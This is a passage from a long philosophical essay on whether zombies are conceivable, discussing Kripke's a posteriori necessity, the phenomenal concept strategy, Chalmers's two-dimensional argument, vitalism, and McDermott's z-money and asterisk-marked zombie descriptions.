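Only step 3 requires laboratory work. Philosophers call the result an a posteriori necessity, a truth that we learn by observation but that could not have been false.

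Someone might reject step 1 and say that "water" is just short for "the clear, drinkable liquid in rivers and lakes". Kripke answers with the example of gold. Suppose we discovered that gold was really blue and only looked yellow because of an optical illusion caused by the air around gold mines. The newspapers would report that gold is blue, not that there is no gold. Iron pyrites looks much like gold but isn't gold. So the look of a substance helps us find it without defining it, and a liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different structure would be "fool's water".

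Some readers will still want to call that other liquid a kind of water. Kripke thinks little depends on this. He says that anyone who feels that way about heat can replace "heat" with "our heat" throughout his text, and we can likewise replace "water" with "our water".

### What we imagined instead

If water could not have lacked H<sub>2</sub>O, we need to explain why it seems that it could have. Kripke does this with the example of the wooden table in his lecture room. He thinks that this table could not have been made of ice, even though it seems that it might have turned out to be a cleverly hardened block of ice from the Thames. He could have had exactly the same evidence, by sight and touch, in front of a different table that was made of ice. That is a real possibility, but we misdescribe it when we say it concerns this table.

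In the same way, someone who imagines water without H<sub>2</sub>O is imagining some other liquid that looks like water. That liquid is possible, and her only mistake is to call it water.

Kripke contrasts this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody had proved when he lectured in 1970. As with Goldbach's conjecture, people who said that it might turn out either true or false were only expressing ignorance. They were not misdescribing a similar situation that really was possible. To explain away an apparent possibility in Kripke's manner, we have to find the real possibility that people have mistaken for it.

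### Why there is no fool's pain

In the 1950s and 1960s, philosophers known as identity theorists proposed that pain is a process in the nervous system, much as lightning is an electrical discharge. Their usual example was the stimulation of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, which in these arguments stands for whatever the right physical process turns out to be. According to *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015), these theorists thought that all such identities were true but might have been false. Kripke argued that they were wrong about both lightning and pain. If pain is C-fibre stimulation, neither could have existed without the other.

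An identity theorist could use this correction to argue that C-fibre stimulation without pain is impossible, just as water without H<sub>2</sub>O is, and that zombies are impossible for the same reason. But then she has to explain why they seem possible, and Kripke argues that the explanation that worked for water fails here.

He compares pain with heat, which is the motion of molecules. Molecules could have moved just as they do without anyone *feeling* heat, and this can make it seem that they could have done so without there being any heat. There might have been no living creatures, or the creatures might have had different nerves, so that light gave them the sensation we get from heat. This explanation works because heat is distinct from the sensation of heat.

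The identity theorist can't explain away our seeming to imagine C-fibre stimulation without pain by saying that we are really imagining C-fibre stimulation that nobody feels as pain. Although pyrites can look like gold without being gold, whatever feels exactly like pain is pain. If nobody feels the stimulation as pain, there is no pain, so she has redescribed the situation she was supposed to show was impossible.

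She might try to separate the two by saying that a brain state counts as a pain only because of what it does, such as making people wince, and that the same state could have existed without doing it, just as Franklin could have existed without being an inventor. Kripke finds this absurd because it would mean that the very pain someone has now could have existed without being a pain, or a sensation of any kind.

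Kripke thinks the failure of the usual comparisons counts heavily against the usual forms of materialism, but he doesn't claim to have refuted physicalism. He says the failure is "no proof that no moves are available", and many physicalists have since tried to find such a move.

### Two ways of thinking about one thing

These physicalists grant that we can conceive of a zombie as stipulated, even after full reflection, and deny only that one could exist. In *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, Papineau counts most contemporary materialists in this group, including himself. Balog takes the same position in *Illuminati, zombies and metaphysical gridlock*.

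Their explanation is known as the phenomenal concept strategy. A phenomenal concept is one we use to think about an experience in terms of what it is like. Someone who has just tasted her first pineapple can think "*that* taste", even if she knows nothing about the tongue or the brain. A neuroscientist can think about the same event as a pattern of activity in certain cells. According to the strategy, both concepts stand for the same physical property, but neither can be worked out from the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Brian Loar calls the first kind of concept recognitional and the second theoretical. Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin add that we use different mental faculties to imagine experiences and physical things.

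If this is right, we should expect zombies to be conceivable even if physicalism is true. Our physical and phenomenal concepts aren't connected, so nobody could reason from P, the physical truths, to a truth about experience thought of in the phenomenal way. Loar asks why we should suppose that two unconnected concepts must stand for two different properties, when the world settles what properties there are.

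Papineau also explains why a gap between brain and experience feels so obvious. When someone thinks "that feeling" about pain, she either has a pain or calls up a faint version of one in imagination. Thinking about nerve cells doesn't produce any pain, so it seems to her that the scientific description leaves the pain out. In that sense it does, but the description can still refer to the pain, just as she can think about measles without getting measles.

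This gives Papineau a reply to Kripke, who had asked why pain and C-fibre stimulation should seem to be the same thing only by accident. Papineau says that they don't seem to be the same thing at all. Cicero and Tully were the same man, but someone who believes they were two men will think that one could have existed without the other. Her false belief explains her mistake, so we don't need to find a lookalike that she has confused with Cicero. On this view, zombies seem possible because pain seems to be something other than brain activity in the actual world.

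The reply avoids Kripke's objection because it doesn't need something that feels like pain but isn't. It also requires the physicalist to admit that her theory seems false. Papineau accepts this and says that physicalism still seems false to him, even though he is convinced that dualism is wrong.

However, none of this is evidence that pain is a brain process. If dualism were true, we could still think about pain by calling up a version of it, and thoughts about nerve cells would still leave us feeling nothing. The strategy shows how physicalism could be true despite appearances, but we need other reasons to believe it, and Balog appeals to its simplicity and explanatory power.

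### Chalmers's two readings

Chalmers thinks Kripke's discovery about water leaves the link between conceivability and possibility intact, because words like "water" can be read in two ways.

In one thought experiment, the liquid in a world's rivers looks and tastes like water but is made of something else, which philosophers call XYZ. If we suppose that our own world has turned out this way, and the chemists made a mistake, then water is XYZ. If we instead take it as settled that our water is H<sub>2</sub>O, and treat the XYZ world as a way things might have been, then its rivers contain no water. Chalmers calls the first reading primary and the second secondary.

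| Term | What it picks out if the XYZ world turns out to be ours | What it picks out if the XYZ world is only a way things might have been |
|---|---|---|
| "water" | XYZ | H<sub>2</sub>O |
| "H<sub>2</sub>O" | H<sub>2</sub>O | H<sub>2</sub>O |
| "pain", on Chalmers's view | whatever feels like pain | whatever feels like pain |

"Water is not H<sub>2</sub>O" is true of the XYZ world on the primary reading and false on the secondary one. So there is a genuine possibility behind what we conceived, and we can find it by using the primary reading. Chalmers thinks that this holds in general. Whenever a statement is ideally conceivable, some possible world makes it true on its primary reading. His two-dimensional argument applies this to zombies, with Q again standing for some truth about experience:

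1. P and not-Q is conceivable.
2. If so, some possible world makes "P and not-Q" true on the primary reading.
3. If some world does that, then either "P and not-Q" is also possible on the secondary reading, or Russellian monism is true.
4. If "P and not-Q" is possible on the secondary reading, physicalism is false.
5. So either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

Step 3 rests partly on the last row of the table. With water, a world can satisfy the primary reading and contain no water, because something else looks like water there. Chalmers, following Kripke, holds that this can't happen with pain. If no state in a world feels like pain, that world contains no pain on either reading. Schroer argues against this claim. If the two readings of "pain" can pick out different states, a world that seems to lack pain on one reading might still contain it on the other, and Chalmers's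 argument would not get past step 3.

Papineau and Balog would reject the argument earlier, at step 2. They think that no possible world makes "P and not-Q" true on any reading. The dualist will ask for another example of something ideally conceivable that no possible world makes true on any reading, and the comparison with water helps physicalists less here than it first seems to.

"Water without H<sub>2</sub>O" keeps the familiar substance and removes its chemistry, whereas a zombie keeps the physics and lacks something familiar. A closer match would be a glass full of H<sub>2</sub>O with no water in it. Suppose someone has a complete physical description of our world, P, including which molecules fill the rivers and how they behave, and also knows where in that world she is. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The 2D Argument Against Materialism* treats an indication of the thinker's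 location as part of P.) If she understands the word "water", she can apparently work out that the rivers contain it. So "P, but no water" is not conceivable in the strict sense. The physicalist needs "P, but no pain" to be conceivable and still impossible, and water is not an example of that.

Papineau doubts that ordinary words work so neatly. People can use the name "Cicero" without understanding what connects it to Cicero, so they might be unable to work out every truth about him from a physical description. But Papineau grants, for the sake of argument, that pain is the only exception. He thinks we should expect this exception, because a phenomenal concept contains a version of the thing it stands for. That makes it seem impossible for the concept to have stood for anything else, but it doesn't show what the experience is made of, so somebody can attend to her pain without knowing that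 it is a process in her nerves.

The physicalist's exception is more credible with an explanation than without one. But it explains why we would overlook the identity if there were one, and a dualist denies that there is. Chalmers makes a related complaint about Loar's account, which he says doesn't justify the claim that physical concepts refer to experiences. In the physicalist's favor, Chalmers's general rule rests on words like "water", and the physicalist has given a reason to think that "pain" works differently.

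### What physics may not describe

The other outcome of the argument is Russellian monism, named after Bertrand Russell. Russellian monists hold that physics describes only how things behave and how they are related. It describes how mass resists acceleration and attracts other mass, but not what mass is in itself. If they are right, "mass", like "water", refers to whatever plays a certain role in our world. In another world, something different might play that role. That world would satisfy P on the primary reading, but on the secondary reading it would not be a full copy of ours, because it would share our world's structure but not its underlying properties.

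Chalmers suggests that the underlying properties in our world might be experiences, or might be "protophenomenal" properties, which make up experiences when enough of them are arranged in the right way. If so, a being that copied only a person's structure could be a zombie, but one that also copied the underlying properties would have experience. A philosopher who says "keep *every* fundamental feature of the person, but remove the experience" would then have unknowingly kept what makes up the experience, so her stipulation would fail in much the same way as "water without H<sub>2</sub>O".

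This would save a kind of physicalism, if we agree to call the underlying properties physical. Chalmers says it has much in common with property dualism and that many physicalists will want to reject it. We would also have to accept as a brute fact that our world's underlying properties provide for experience, while others that play the same role would not. The powerful-qualities view would rule out such a difference.

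According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Goff regards this outcome as a loophole and proposes to close it by replacing zombies with ghosts, which have experience but no physical nature at all. If ghosts are possible, experience can exist without anything physical, however broadly we use the word "physical". But a physicalist who doubts that we can really conceive of zombies will probably have similar doubts about ghosts.

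### Do zombies have phenomenal concepts?

In 2007 Chalmers attacked the phenomenal concept strategy. Let C be the feature of our minds that is supposed to explain why we see a gap between brain and experience. For Papineau, C is the fact that we have phenomenal concepts. Chalmers asks whether we can conceive of a world where all our physical truths hold but C is absent.

If we can, then there is a gap between the physical truths and C, just as there is for experience, and physicalists have explained one gap by introducing another. If we can't, then C follows from the physical truths, so zombies would have C too. But zombies, as we conceive of them, are not in our position, because they have no experiences to know about. C would then fail to explain what is distinctive about our position.

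Papineau accepts both halves of the dilemma. A phenomenal concept contains a version of an experience, and physicalists already hold that we can think about any experience in two ways. We can conceive of the physical truths without C if we think of that experience in terms of how it feels, but not if we think of it as a physical process or in terms of what it does. But these are two ways of thinking about one thing, and what C can explain doesn't depend on which we use.

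On the first half, Papineau says the new gap has the same explanation as the old one. Thinking about our phenomenal concepts by their feel requires further phenomenal concepts, and these are just as unconnected to physics. Chalmers objects that the explanation either is circular or leads to an endless regress. Papineau replies that he is "happy to go on as long as he is". This seems fair. The regress would be a problem if the first explanation depended on the second to be true. But if the experience in a phenomenal concept is a brain process, it is one whether or not anybody asks about the next gap.

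Chalmers thinks an account that also fits beings with no inner life can't be a full account of ours. Papineau replies that no such beings could exist. If physicalism is true, an exact physical copy of a person has all of that person's experience. When we conceive of the copy as a zombie, we apply our physical concepts to it and withhold our phenomenal ones. The difference between the copy and the person is only in how we think about them, so it isn't something a physical account has left out.

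That is probably the best answer available to this kind of physicalist, and it shows her position is consistent. But it assumes that experience is physical, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that. In 1999 Balog thought she could reduce Chalmers's argument to absurdity, but she now sees a stalemate. She thinks each side can defend itself against the other's attacks but looks question-begging to the other, and that neither reasoning nor observation can decide between them.

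### Where McDermott disagrees

Some physicalists think their colleagues conceded too much by agreeing that zombies are conceivable. In *Inconceivable Minds*, Ross (2013) argues that the phenomenal concept strategy requires us to credit zombies with beliefs about their own supposed experiences. She thinks the usual account of those beliefs leads to creatures whose minds would be incompatible with it. She wants physicalists to reconsider the strategy and ask again whether they can conceive of zombies at all.

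McDermott also denies that zombies are conceivable. Papineau holds that the concept of a zombie is stable. Someone could learn all of neuroscience, accept that pain is a brain process, and still think of a being with that process and no pain. Her concept would not turn into the concept of a person, however long she worked on it. If she could build the being, it would feel pain, because the process she had put into it would *be* pain, but she could not have worked this out from her concept alone.

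McDermott says that the concept itself changes when someone fills it in. He can't establish this by citing an identity like that of water and H<sub>2</sub>O, because such an identity can make a thing impossible without making it inconceivable. If he is right, the phenomenal concept strategy might still explain why zombies seem conceivable at first, but Papineau and Balog are wrong to add that zombies remain conceivable after full reflection.

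## Health, life and money: features made up of the rest

Nobody could take away a brick wall and leave every brick where it was. A wall is just bricks in a certain arrangement, and anyone who knows what a wall is can see this without chemistry. If experience were related to the workings of the brain in the same way, removing it while keeping those workings would be inconceivable as well as impossible, a conclusion McDermott couldn't get from the comparison with water.

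Health, life and the value of money make better tests than a wall, because it is easier to think of them as something extra. Few people would think of a wall as something extra that the bricks might lack.

### Health without a health part

Owen Flanagan and Thomas Polger asked what advantage consciousness gave to the animals that evolved it, since learning, for example, can go on without it. Dennett (1995), in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, replied with a parody that he called "health inessentialism". In it, he supposes that something unhealthy could in principle do whatever a healthy body can do, such as pole vaulting or swimming the English Channel, and asks what health is for.

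A swimmer's health does nothing for her beyond what her heart, lungs and muscles do, because being healthy consists in such parts working properly. Dennett says the question of what health adds seems deep only to someone who takes health for something extra. To imagine removing it while "leaving all bodily functions and powers intact", we would have to picture a "health-module" that a body might or might not contain. He thinks people who imagine removing consciousness while leaving every cognitive system in place make the same mistake.

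Suppose we stipulate that a woman who has just climbed Everest is unhealthy. A doctor will ask what is wrong with her. She might have a tumour too small to cause symptoms. She would then be unhealthy, but some of her cells would also have lost the power to stop dividing. If every part of her works as it should and will go on doing so, the doctor has nothing to diagnose. So we can take away her health and keep her other features the same if those features cover only what she can do this week, but not if they cover all her bodily powers.

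This works only for bodily health. If health includes feeling well, it is partly a matter of experience, and a dualist will say that a zombie lacks that part.

Dennett calls the mistake about consciousness "a fallacy of subtraction", and his account of pain suggests how someone might make it. In simple animals, damage sensors connect more or less directly to the muscles. People have this wiring too, but they can override it, as when someone keeps hold of a scalding dish because it belonged to her grandmother. On Dennett's account, the conflict between this alarm and her other aims has many effects: she remembers it, dwells on how awful it was, complains, and resolves to use oven gloves. Flanagan and Polger accept that evolution can explain the alarm, but they also want an explanation of the feeling. Dennett answers that the feeling is spread across all these further effects. If we start with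 human pain and subtract only the sort of alarm an insect has, much remains, and we may fail to recognise that the remainder is machinery too.

That plausibly explains one way to go wrong. But someone can imagine a zombie more carefully and leave the memories, the dread and the complaints in place. She is then imagining what Dennett calls a "zimbo", a zombie that can reflect on its own states, and she may still believe that something is missing. Dennett allows that some philosophers may avoid the mistake. He is convinced that belief in zombies would die out if everyone imagined them properly, but admits he can't prove it a priori.

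He has also put the point in the slogan "subtract the functions and nothing is left". Chalmers, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, objects that the argument has the wrong form. Colours have hue, saturation and brightness. If we take the hue away from a colour, perhaps nothing worth calling a colour remains, but that doesn't make colour nothing but hue. (Arguably a grey remains, but the logical point doesn't depend on the example.) Similarly, experience might need the functions without consisting of them.

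Cottrell, discussing whether zombies are conceivable, describes the test that matters, which is to subtract the supposed residue and leave everything physical and functional in place. We can't do this with health, and we can see why. Some people say they can do it with experience, and others say they can't. The comparison with health illustrates what Dennett thinks experience is like, but we need a further reason to agree with him.

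### Could a vitalist imagine a lifeless duplicate?

Life might provide that reason, because people once thought about it much as dualists think about experience. Vitalists held that living things depend on something beyond ordinary physics and chemistry. Dennett has claimed that if Chalmers's argument about consciousness worked, a similar argument would prove vitalism. He imagines a vitalist who grants that science can explain growth, healing and reproduction but insists that it has left out life.

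Chalmers replies that there were no such vitalists. He calls the problems of explaining how a system performs functions, such as telling things apart and reporting on its own states, the "easy" problems of consciousness. The "hard" problem is explaining why performing these functions comes with experience. In his view, life raised only problems about how functions are performed. Vitalists asked how a merely physical system could reproduce or adapt, not why reproduction and adaptation came with life as well.

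This is true of Hans Driesch, the best-known vitalist of the twentieth century. LaPorte (2008), in *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?*, describes how Driesch came to his view. Wilhelm Roux had killed one cell of a dividing frog egg, and the surviving cell grew into half an embryo. Roux took this to show that an embryo develops mechanically, with each cell carrying the instructions for its own part. In 1891 Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a whole animal. He concluded that physics and chemistry only partly determine how an embryo develops, and that an immaterial "entelechy" determines the rest.

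Driesch could not have accepted a lifeless duplicate that developed normally, because he thought an embryo without its entelechy should develop abnormally. Descartes similarly thought that we would soon notice if a human body had no mind. The chemist Justus Liebig thought that digestion needed a vital force, on a par with gravity, to regulate it, so on his view a body without that force should digest badly.

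Biochemists could therefore prove such views wrong. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance found in urine, by ordinary chemical means. LaPorte shows that this didn't finish vitalism, though many textbooks say it did. Vitalists instead claimed a little less after each defeat. Jöns Jakob Berzelius answered that urea must not be a fully organic compound. Wöhler had also obtained one of his ingredients from an animal's horn, so life might still have played a part. In 1845 Hermann Kolbe made acetic acid from wholly inorganic materials. Decades after Wöhler, Louis Pasteur still maintained that fermentation needs living organisms, which also proved false.

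According to LaPorte, the philosopher John Searle finds this history encouraging because life no longer seems mysterious now that we understand the processes involved, and consciousness should also stop seeming mysterious once we understand it as well. LaPorte thinks Searle misreads what the experiments settled, which was whether chemistry did a certain job. Nobody had doubted that if chemistry did the job, the job would be done. If we know how the chemicals in food react in the gut, and we know that digestion means breaking food down so that the body can use it, we can't accept that these reactions happen and still deny that digestion is happening.

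LaPorte thinks that pain is different. He imagines a wounded soldier whose brain damage leaves his C-fibres intact, but who tastes beer instead of feeling pain when they fire. We would have to give up the supposed link between C-fibres and pain, but we could keep every law about how nerve cells fire. However, because the soldier's brain is damaged, a physicalist can reply that pain depended on more of the brain than the C-fibres, and that losing the other part explains why he tastes beer. This reply would not work for an undamaged duplicate of an ordinary brain that tasted beer, but nobody has shown that such a duplicate is conceivable in the strict sense.

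### Vitalists who were not asking how bodies work

Garrett (2006) challenges Chalmers's history in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, arguing that the comparison with life has merit and that scepticism is in order.

In an earlier study, *Vitalism and Teleology in the Natural Philosophy of Nehemiah Grew*, Garrett (2003) describes a vitalist rather like the one Dennett imagined. Grew, an English naturalist, argued in 1701 that life is incorporeal and that atoms, whatever their shapes, are not the kind of thing that can be alive. Someone who believes this has a reason to deny that any arrangement of atoms is alive, however well it works. He could conceive of a working duplicate of a frog and say that it lacked life, and no experiment on frogs would change his mind.

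Some vitalists of that period could not have said this. *Vitalistic Approaches to Life in Early Modern England* groups Grew with Henry More and Ralph Cudworth, who were also dualists about life. But Francis Glisson, Margaret Cavendish and Anne Conway took life to be a property of matter itself, so on their view a duplicate made of the same matter would have to be alive. Their position resembles Russellian monism about experience.

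So Chalmers overstates his case when he says that there never was a hard problem of life, "even for vitalists". Grew also gives dualists a reason to worry. He was sure that no arrangement of matter could amount to life, and hardly anyone who understands how a cell works would now agree with him. Perhaps in three hundred years, people who are sure that no arrangement of matter could amount to experience will seem just as mistaken.

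A dualist can reply that Grew's conviction may not have been about life alone. According to LaPorte, eighteenth-century vitalists attributed the phenomena of both life and mind to one life spirit. Some people who felt sure that matter couldn't live may really have been sure that it couldn't *feel*. As late as 1939, one of the main arguments for vitalism in a book by L. R. Wheeler was that mind exists. Discoveries about urea and fermentation don't answer that argument.

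Chalmers says something similar about light. Paul Churchland imagined an earlier thinker who insists that a universe physically just like ours could be completely dark. Chalmers answers that this makes sense only if we mean a universe where light travels as usual but nobody has the experience of seeing, so the puzzle about light is really about experience.

The later history gives Chalmers some support. Garrett, in a chapter on the vitalists of the early twentieth century, notes that many materialists in biology conceded that the mind was a separate problem. They had given up the vital spirit without concluding that they must give up experience too. Their opinion carries little weight, because they knew little about the brain, but it suggests that people could tell the two problems apart before philosophers began arguing about zombies.

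McGill University's *When the History of Science Sheds Light on the Philosophy of Mind* suggests that the question "What is consciousness?" may fade, as "What is life?" has, once scientists have described the components. Perhaps it will, but people can drop a question without answering it. Garrett says that the Second World War interrupted the debate about vitalism and that people largely forgot it after the discovery of the double helix.

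Some scientists have revived the idea that life poses a hard problem. Davies (2016), in *The "Hard Problem" of Life*, argues that the problem is how information can affect the world, and suspects that known physics won't solve it. But this is a question about how something has its effects, so by Chalmers's definition it is an easy problem, though it may take centuries to solve.

### When the description is incomplete

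A chemist in 1800 who listed everything she knew about a frog could truthfully say that something might fit the whole list without growing or healing, because the list would include no enzymes, no genes and almost nothing about cells. But she would be wrong to conclude that growth needs a non-physical ingredient. A complete list would guarantee growth, though she couldn't have known that from her own.

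Daniel Stoljar thinks that we may be in her position when we try to conceive of a zombie. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, experience may exist in every possible world where the physical facts hold, even though we don't yet know which of those facts ensure this. So someone who imagines the physical facts she knows without experience may not have conceived of P without experience.

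She can't solve this by adding "and all the other physical facts, whatever they are". In the logic puzzle about A, B, C and D, someone who has read only the first three lines can add "and the fourth line, whatever it says", but he still can't tell that the fourth line helps to force D to be true.

A dualist will say that she does know enough about the missing facts. Chalmers says that we observe only the structure and function of external objects. If so, future discoveries will add more structure and function, and he thinks no amount of either will settle the question about experience. The chemist's case was different because growth is something a body does, so more facts about what its parts do were what she needed.

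Stoljar's supporters have two replies. They can say that some of the missing facts are not about structure and function, which brings them close to Russellian monism. Or they can ask how anyone knows that more structure and function would never be enough, when nobody has seen a complete account. The second reply seems fair, but it doesn't show that the complete account *would* be enough, so, like van Inwagen's caution, it counts against McDermott and Dennett as much as against dualists.

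We don't face this difficulty with health. Medicine is also incomplete, but we know what kind of fact determines whether someone is healthy, so we can already say that a body in which everything works properly would be healthy. Dennett thinks we also know what kind of fact determines whether someone is conscious. A dualist disputes this, so she will not accept the comparison with health as an answer to Stoljar.

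### Money without value

Money is a simpler example, because there are no undiscovered facts about banknotes to surprise us. McDermott offers it as a good match for the zombie. He imagines a community whose members believe that paper dollars have intrinsic value beyond how people treat them, and that this value explains why everybody wants dollars. They then describe a "z-money" world in which dollars have no intrinsic value, but everyone treats them exactly as we do.

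In that world a woman who wins a large pot at poker is delighted. A man who gives a dollar to a beggar thinks he has done some good, and the beggar can buy food with it. The community meant to leave value out of this world, but McDermott says the value that people attach to dollars takes its place exactly. He calls this "*V", using the asterisk to mark something that plays the role of the real thing while leaving open whether it *is* the real thing. He says *V has all the properties that intrinsic value was supposed to have, so there is no real difference between the two worlds.

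A banknote's value depends on what people are prepared to do with it. On 8 November 2016 the Indian government announced that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would no longer be legal tender from midnight. Holders had until the end of the year to deposit them in a bank. The notes lost value although their paper and ink did not change. To take that value away, the government had to change what shops and banks would accept, because nobody could have removed it just by changing a definition while everyone went on accepting the notes.

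### A role and what fills it

McDermott's talk of a hole and its filling relies on a distinction between a role, which is a job that something may do, and its filler, which is whatever does that job. The two can be separated, much as the last position in a train and car E were. If a referee sends off a football team's goalkeeper, Anna, and a defender puts on the gloves, the team has lost Anna but still has a goalkeeper.

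A word like "goalkeeper" applies to whatever does a certain job, so a philosopher who uses such a word to stipulate that a feature is absent fails whenever something that remains does that job. She may succeed with a word like "Anna", which names a particular individual, because someone else can do Anna's job without being Anna.

"Value" in the ordinary sense is the same kind of concept as "goalkeeper". If people reliably accept a note in exchange for food, and would work all morning to get one, the note has value, and there is no further question whether the value is real. The z-money world has this kind of value after all, because its people's attitudes and habits are enough for it.

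"Intrinsic value", as the community understands it, is more like "Anna". It is supposed to pick out a particular thing that is in the dollar whatever anyone thinks, and *V is not that thing. The two differ in their properties, although McDermott says they have exactly the same ones. Suppose everybody dies and one dollar survives in a drawer. If it had intrinsic value, it still does, but it no longer has *V, because nobody is left to want it. Intrinsic value was also supposed to explain why people want dollars, whereas *V consists in their wanting them.

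So the stipulation succeeds in one sense. The z-money world has no intrinsic value, and nothing in it takes the place of that exact thing. But the community should learn that our own world is probably the same. They believed in intrinsic value because they thought people's attitudes depended on it. Once they see that people might want dollars simply because others will accept them, they no longer have that reason to believe in it.

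This leaves two ways to apply the example to experience. If experience is like ordinary value, the zombie has it. If it is like intrinsic value, neither the zombie nor we have it. McDermott wants to show that the concept of a zombie is the concept of a person, and either result would remove the difference between them. But most people who say that a zombie would have experience don't mean that nobody has any.

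Chalmers rejects both. He says much the same about light as we have just said about money. If someone claims that light has "luminescence", something beyond what light does and how it looks, we have no good reason to believe in it. But he argues that experience is one of the things we want to explain, not something we believe in because it explains something else. Believers in intrinsic value could give up their explanation and still have everything they wanted to explain, but someone with toothache can't give up the ache in this way.

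Chalmers admits that his arguments take experience for granted, understood as distinct from every function, and that Dennett disputes this starting point. He defends it by citing informal surveys in which most people, even at Dennett's own university, Tufts, say that something more than functions needs explaining. These surveys are weak evidence, since most of the people in McDermott's example would presumably endorse intrinsic value if surveyed. If Chalmers is entitled to his starting point, it is because of what each of us can notice when we are in pain.

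### The counterfeit note and the sunburnt skin

Some features can be absent even when we keep everything else about an object. Suppose a forger makes a perfect copy of a banknote, with the right paper and ink and a serial number that no other note carries. No machine can distinguish it from a genuine note, and every shop accepts it. It still isn't genuine, because the central bank didn't issue it.

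The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a similar example. Two people have red, peeling skin in exactly the same condition, but one fell asleep on a beach and the other got burnt in some other way. Only the first is sunburnt, because sunburn is by definition caused by the sun. A doctor who examined only their skin could not tell which of them was sunburnt. She would prescribe the same cream for both, and neither burn need hurt more than the other.

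The note and the skin lack only a history, so they can do whatever the originals can do. LaPorte mentions shoppers who pay extra for "natural" vitamins, though vitamin C from an orange is no different from vitamin C made in a laboratory. The shoppers do get a molecule that grew on a tree, but it won't do them any more good.

Value and genuineness don't always go together. The forger's note has value as long as nobody detects it, but it isn't genuine. One of the old Indian notes, found behind a wardrobe years later, is genuine but won't buy anything. Shopkeepers would stop accepting the forged note if they found out about it, so a note's value depends on what people *believe* about its past, while its genuineness depends on the past itself.

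Genuineness seems at first to support someone who believes in zombies, because two things can be alike in every detail that an examination could reveal while only one of them is genuine. The feature is also real, since courts send people to prison over it.

But a counterfeit matches the note but not its past. If we enlarge the remainder to include that past, the remainder then implies that the note is genuine. It would be a contradiction to say that the central bank designed, printed and issued a note in the usual way and that the note isn't genuine. The same goes for skin that looks sunburnt if we include the afternoon on the beach.

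The remainder in the zombie argument, P, covers the whole universe throughout its history, so the zombie's ancestors evolved as ours did, and he was born and grew up as his twin did. If experience depended on a person's history, the zombie would have experience too, because he has the right history. Genuineness would help the zombie argument only if a banknote could fail to be genuine in a universe physically identical to ours throughout its history.

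Davidson also imagined a case in which only the past is missing. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact copy of him, which walks off and talks to his friends. He argued that the copy wouldn't mean anything by its words, because it had never learned them or met the people it seemed to remember. This is easier to believe about meaning than about pain. The copy can't remember friends it has never met, but if it stubs its toe, few of us would need to know its past to decide whether that hurts. Even if pain did depend on the past, that wouldn't be a problem for physicalism, because the past is made of physical facts too.

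### Is experience more like value?

Value is therefore the better model of the two, at least for someone who thinks that experience depends on how a being works now. But value differs from experience in a way that is easy to miss in McDermott's example. A banknote contributes almost nothing to its own value, which comes from other people wanting the note and doesn't require the note to want anything.

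Other people can't supply experience in this way. If a whole town agreed to treat a doll as though it could be hungry or sad, the doll would still feel nothing. Nor would a man's toothache stop if everyone came to believe he felt no pain. So if anything fills the place of experience in a zombie's case, it must be in the zombie itself.

McDermott says that the zombie contains states and events that fill the experience-shaped hole exactly, as *V fills the hole in the z-money world. Whether this is right depends on how we describe experience. If we describe it only by what it does, the zombie's inner states fill the hole by definition. If we also include what pain feels like, a dualist will say that they leave part of the hole empty. In the case of money, the community could say what intrinsic value had that *V lacked: it would survive in the drawer after everyone had died. McDermott challenges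 the dualist to name a comparable property that a person's pain has and the matching state in the zombie does not.

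## A zombie described in full: McDermott's argument that the concept becomes that of a person

McDermott thinks that nobody can name such a property, and in his main argument he looks for one. He grants that the zombie experiences nothing, describes everything else about it, and asks what is missing. He doesn't start by defining pain by what it does, because a dualist would reject that definition at once.

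### Marking the doubtful words

Anyone who describes a zombie in detail soon needs words, such as "believe", that may not apply to it. Zombie philosophers publish papers about consciousness, but it is unclear whether they believe what they write. McDermott marks every such word with an asterisk, as he does with *V, to avoid deciding whether a zombie's *belief is really belief. In this notation, zombies *believe that they have *experiences and *wonder how physics could explain these *experiences. Some *argue that there could be creatures just like themselves who *experience nothing.

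With this notation, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A zombie is physically identical to a person but, by stipulation, has no experience.
2. So for each of the person's experiences, the zombie has a state with the same physical causes and effects. We can mark it with an asterisk, as in *pain or *sight.
3. Call all these states and events together *E.
4. Nobody can name a property that experience has and *E lacks.
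5. So a full description of a zombie matches a full description of a person, apart from the bare statement that the zombie is not one.
6. So the concept of a zombie is the concept of a person, and zombies are inconceivable, or conceivable only in a trivial way.

A dualist can accept the first three steps. To support step 4, McDermott uses the example of pain. He borrows the philosopher Ned Block's phrase "ersatz pain" for a state that does what pain does without the feeling.

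Suppose a zombie called Harry bangs his knee. McDermott lists six features of Harry's *pain. Harry strongly *wants it to stop. It can be anything from trivial to *agonising. It grabs his *attention, and is harder to ignore the worse it gets. A torturer could use it against him by offering to stop in return for something. Harry *feels it in some part of his body, perhaps only "somewhere in the knee area", and a zombie amputee might *feel it in a leg he no longer has. The *pain also lasts for a time and may throb.

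McDermott then extends the list to sight, hearing, smell, mood, nostalgia and every other kind of experience. The stipulation guarantees a match in each case, so he doesn't describe them one at a time. He also goes beyond sensations. If Harry scrapes a parked van, he is exactly as likely as his human twin to leave a note for the owner, and he *deliberates first. There could be a zombie Dante and a zombie Marquis de Sade. McDermott says that however far we go into the concept of a zombie, we find ourselves in some part of the concept of a person.

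A zombie doesn't guess at what is in front of him, and he will stand before a Rothko and admire the colours. This makes his condition unlike a familiar disability such as blindsight. People with blindsight, which is caused by brain damage, say that they see nothing in part of their visual field but can guess what is there better than chance. Some zombies are *blind, and the others differ from them just as sighted people differ from blind people.

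### Telling a zombie what it lacks

McDermott imagines a visitor who tells a zombie that his inner life is empty. The zombie asks whether, if he were like the visitor, colours would be more vibrant, pain more intense and food tastier. The visitor says no. The zombie then asks whether Brahms would sound more beautiful. The visitor asks whether Brahms *sounds *beautiful to him now, and when the zombie says it does, the visitor says no again. He adds that his answer would be the same if the zombie didn't care for Brahms, because everything would seem exactly the way it *seems already. The zombie asks him to repeat that, and the visitor realises that nobody can hear the asterisks when he speaks.

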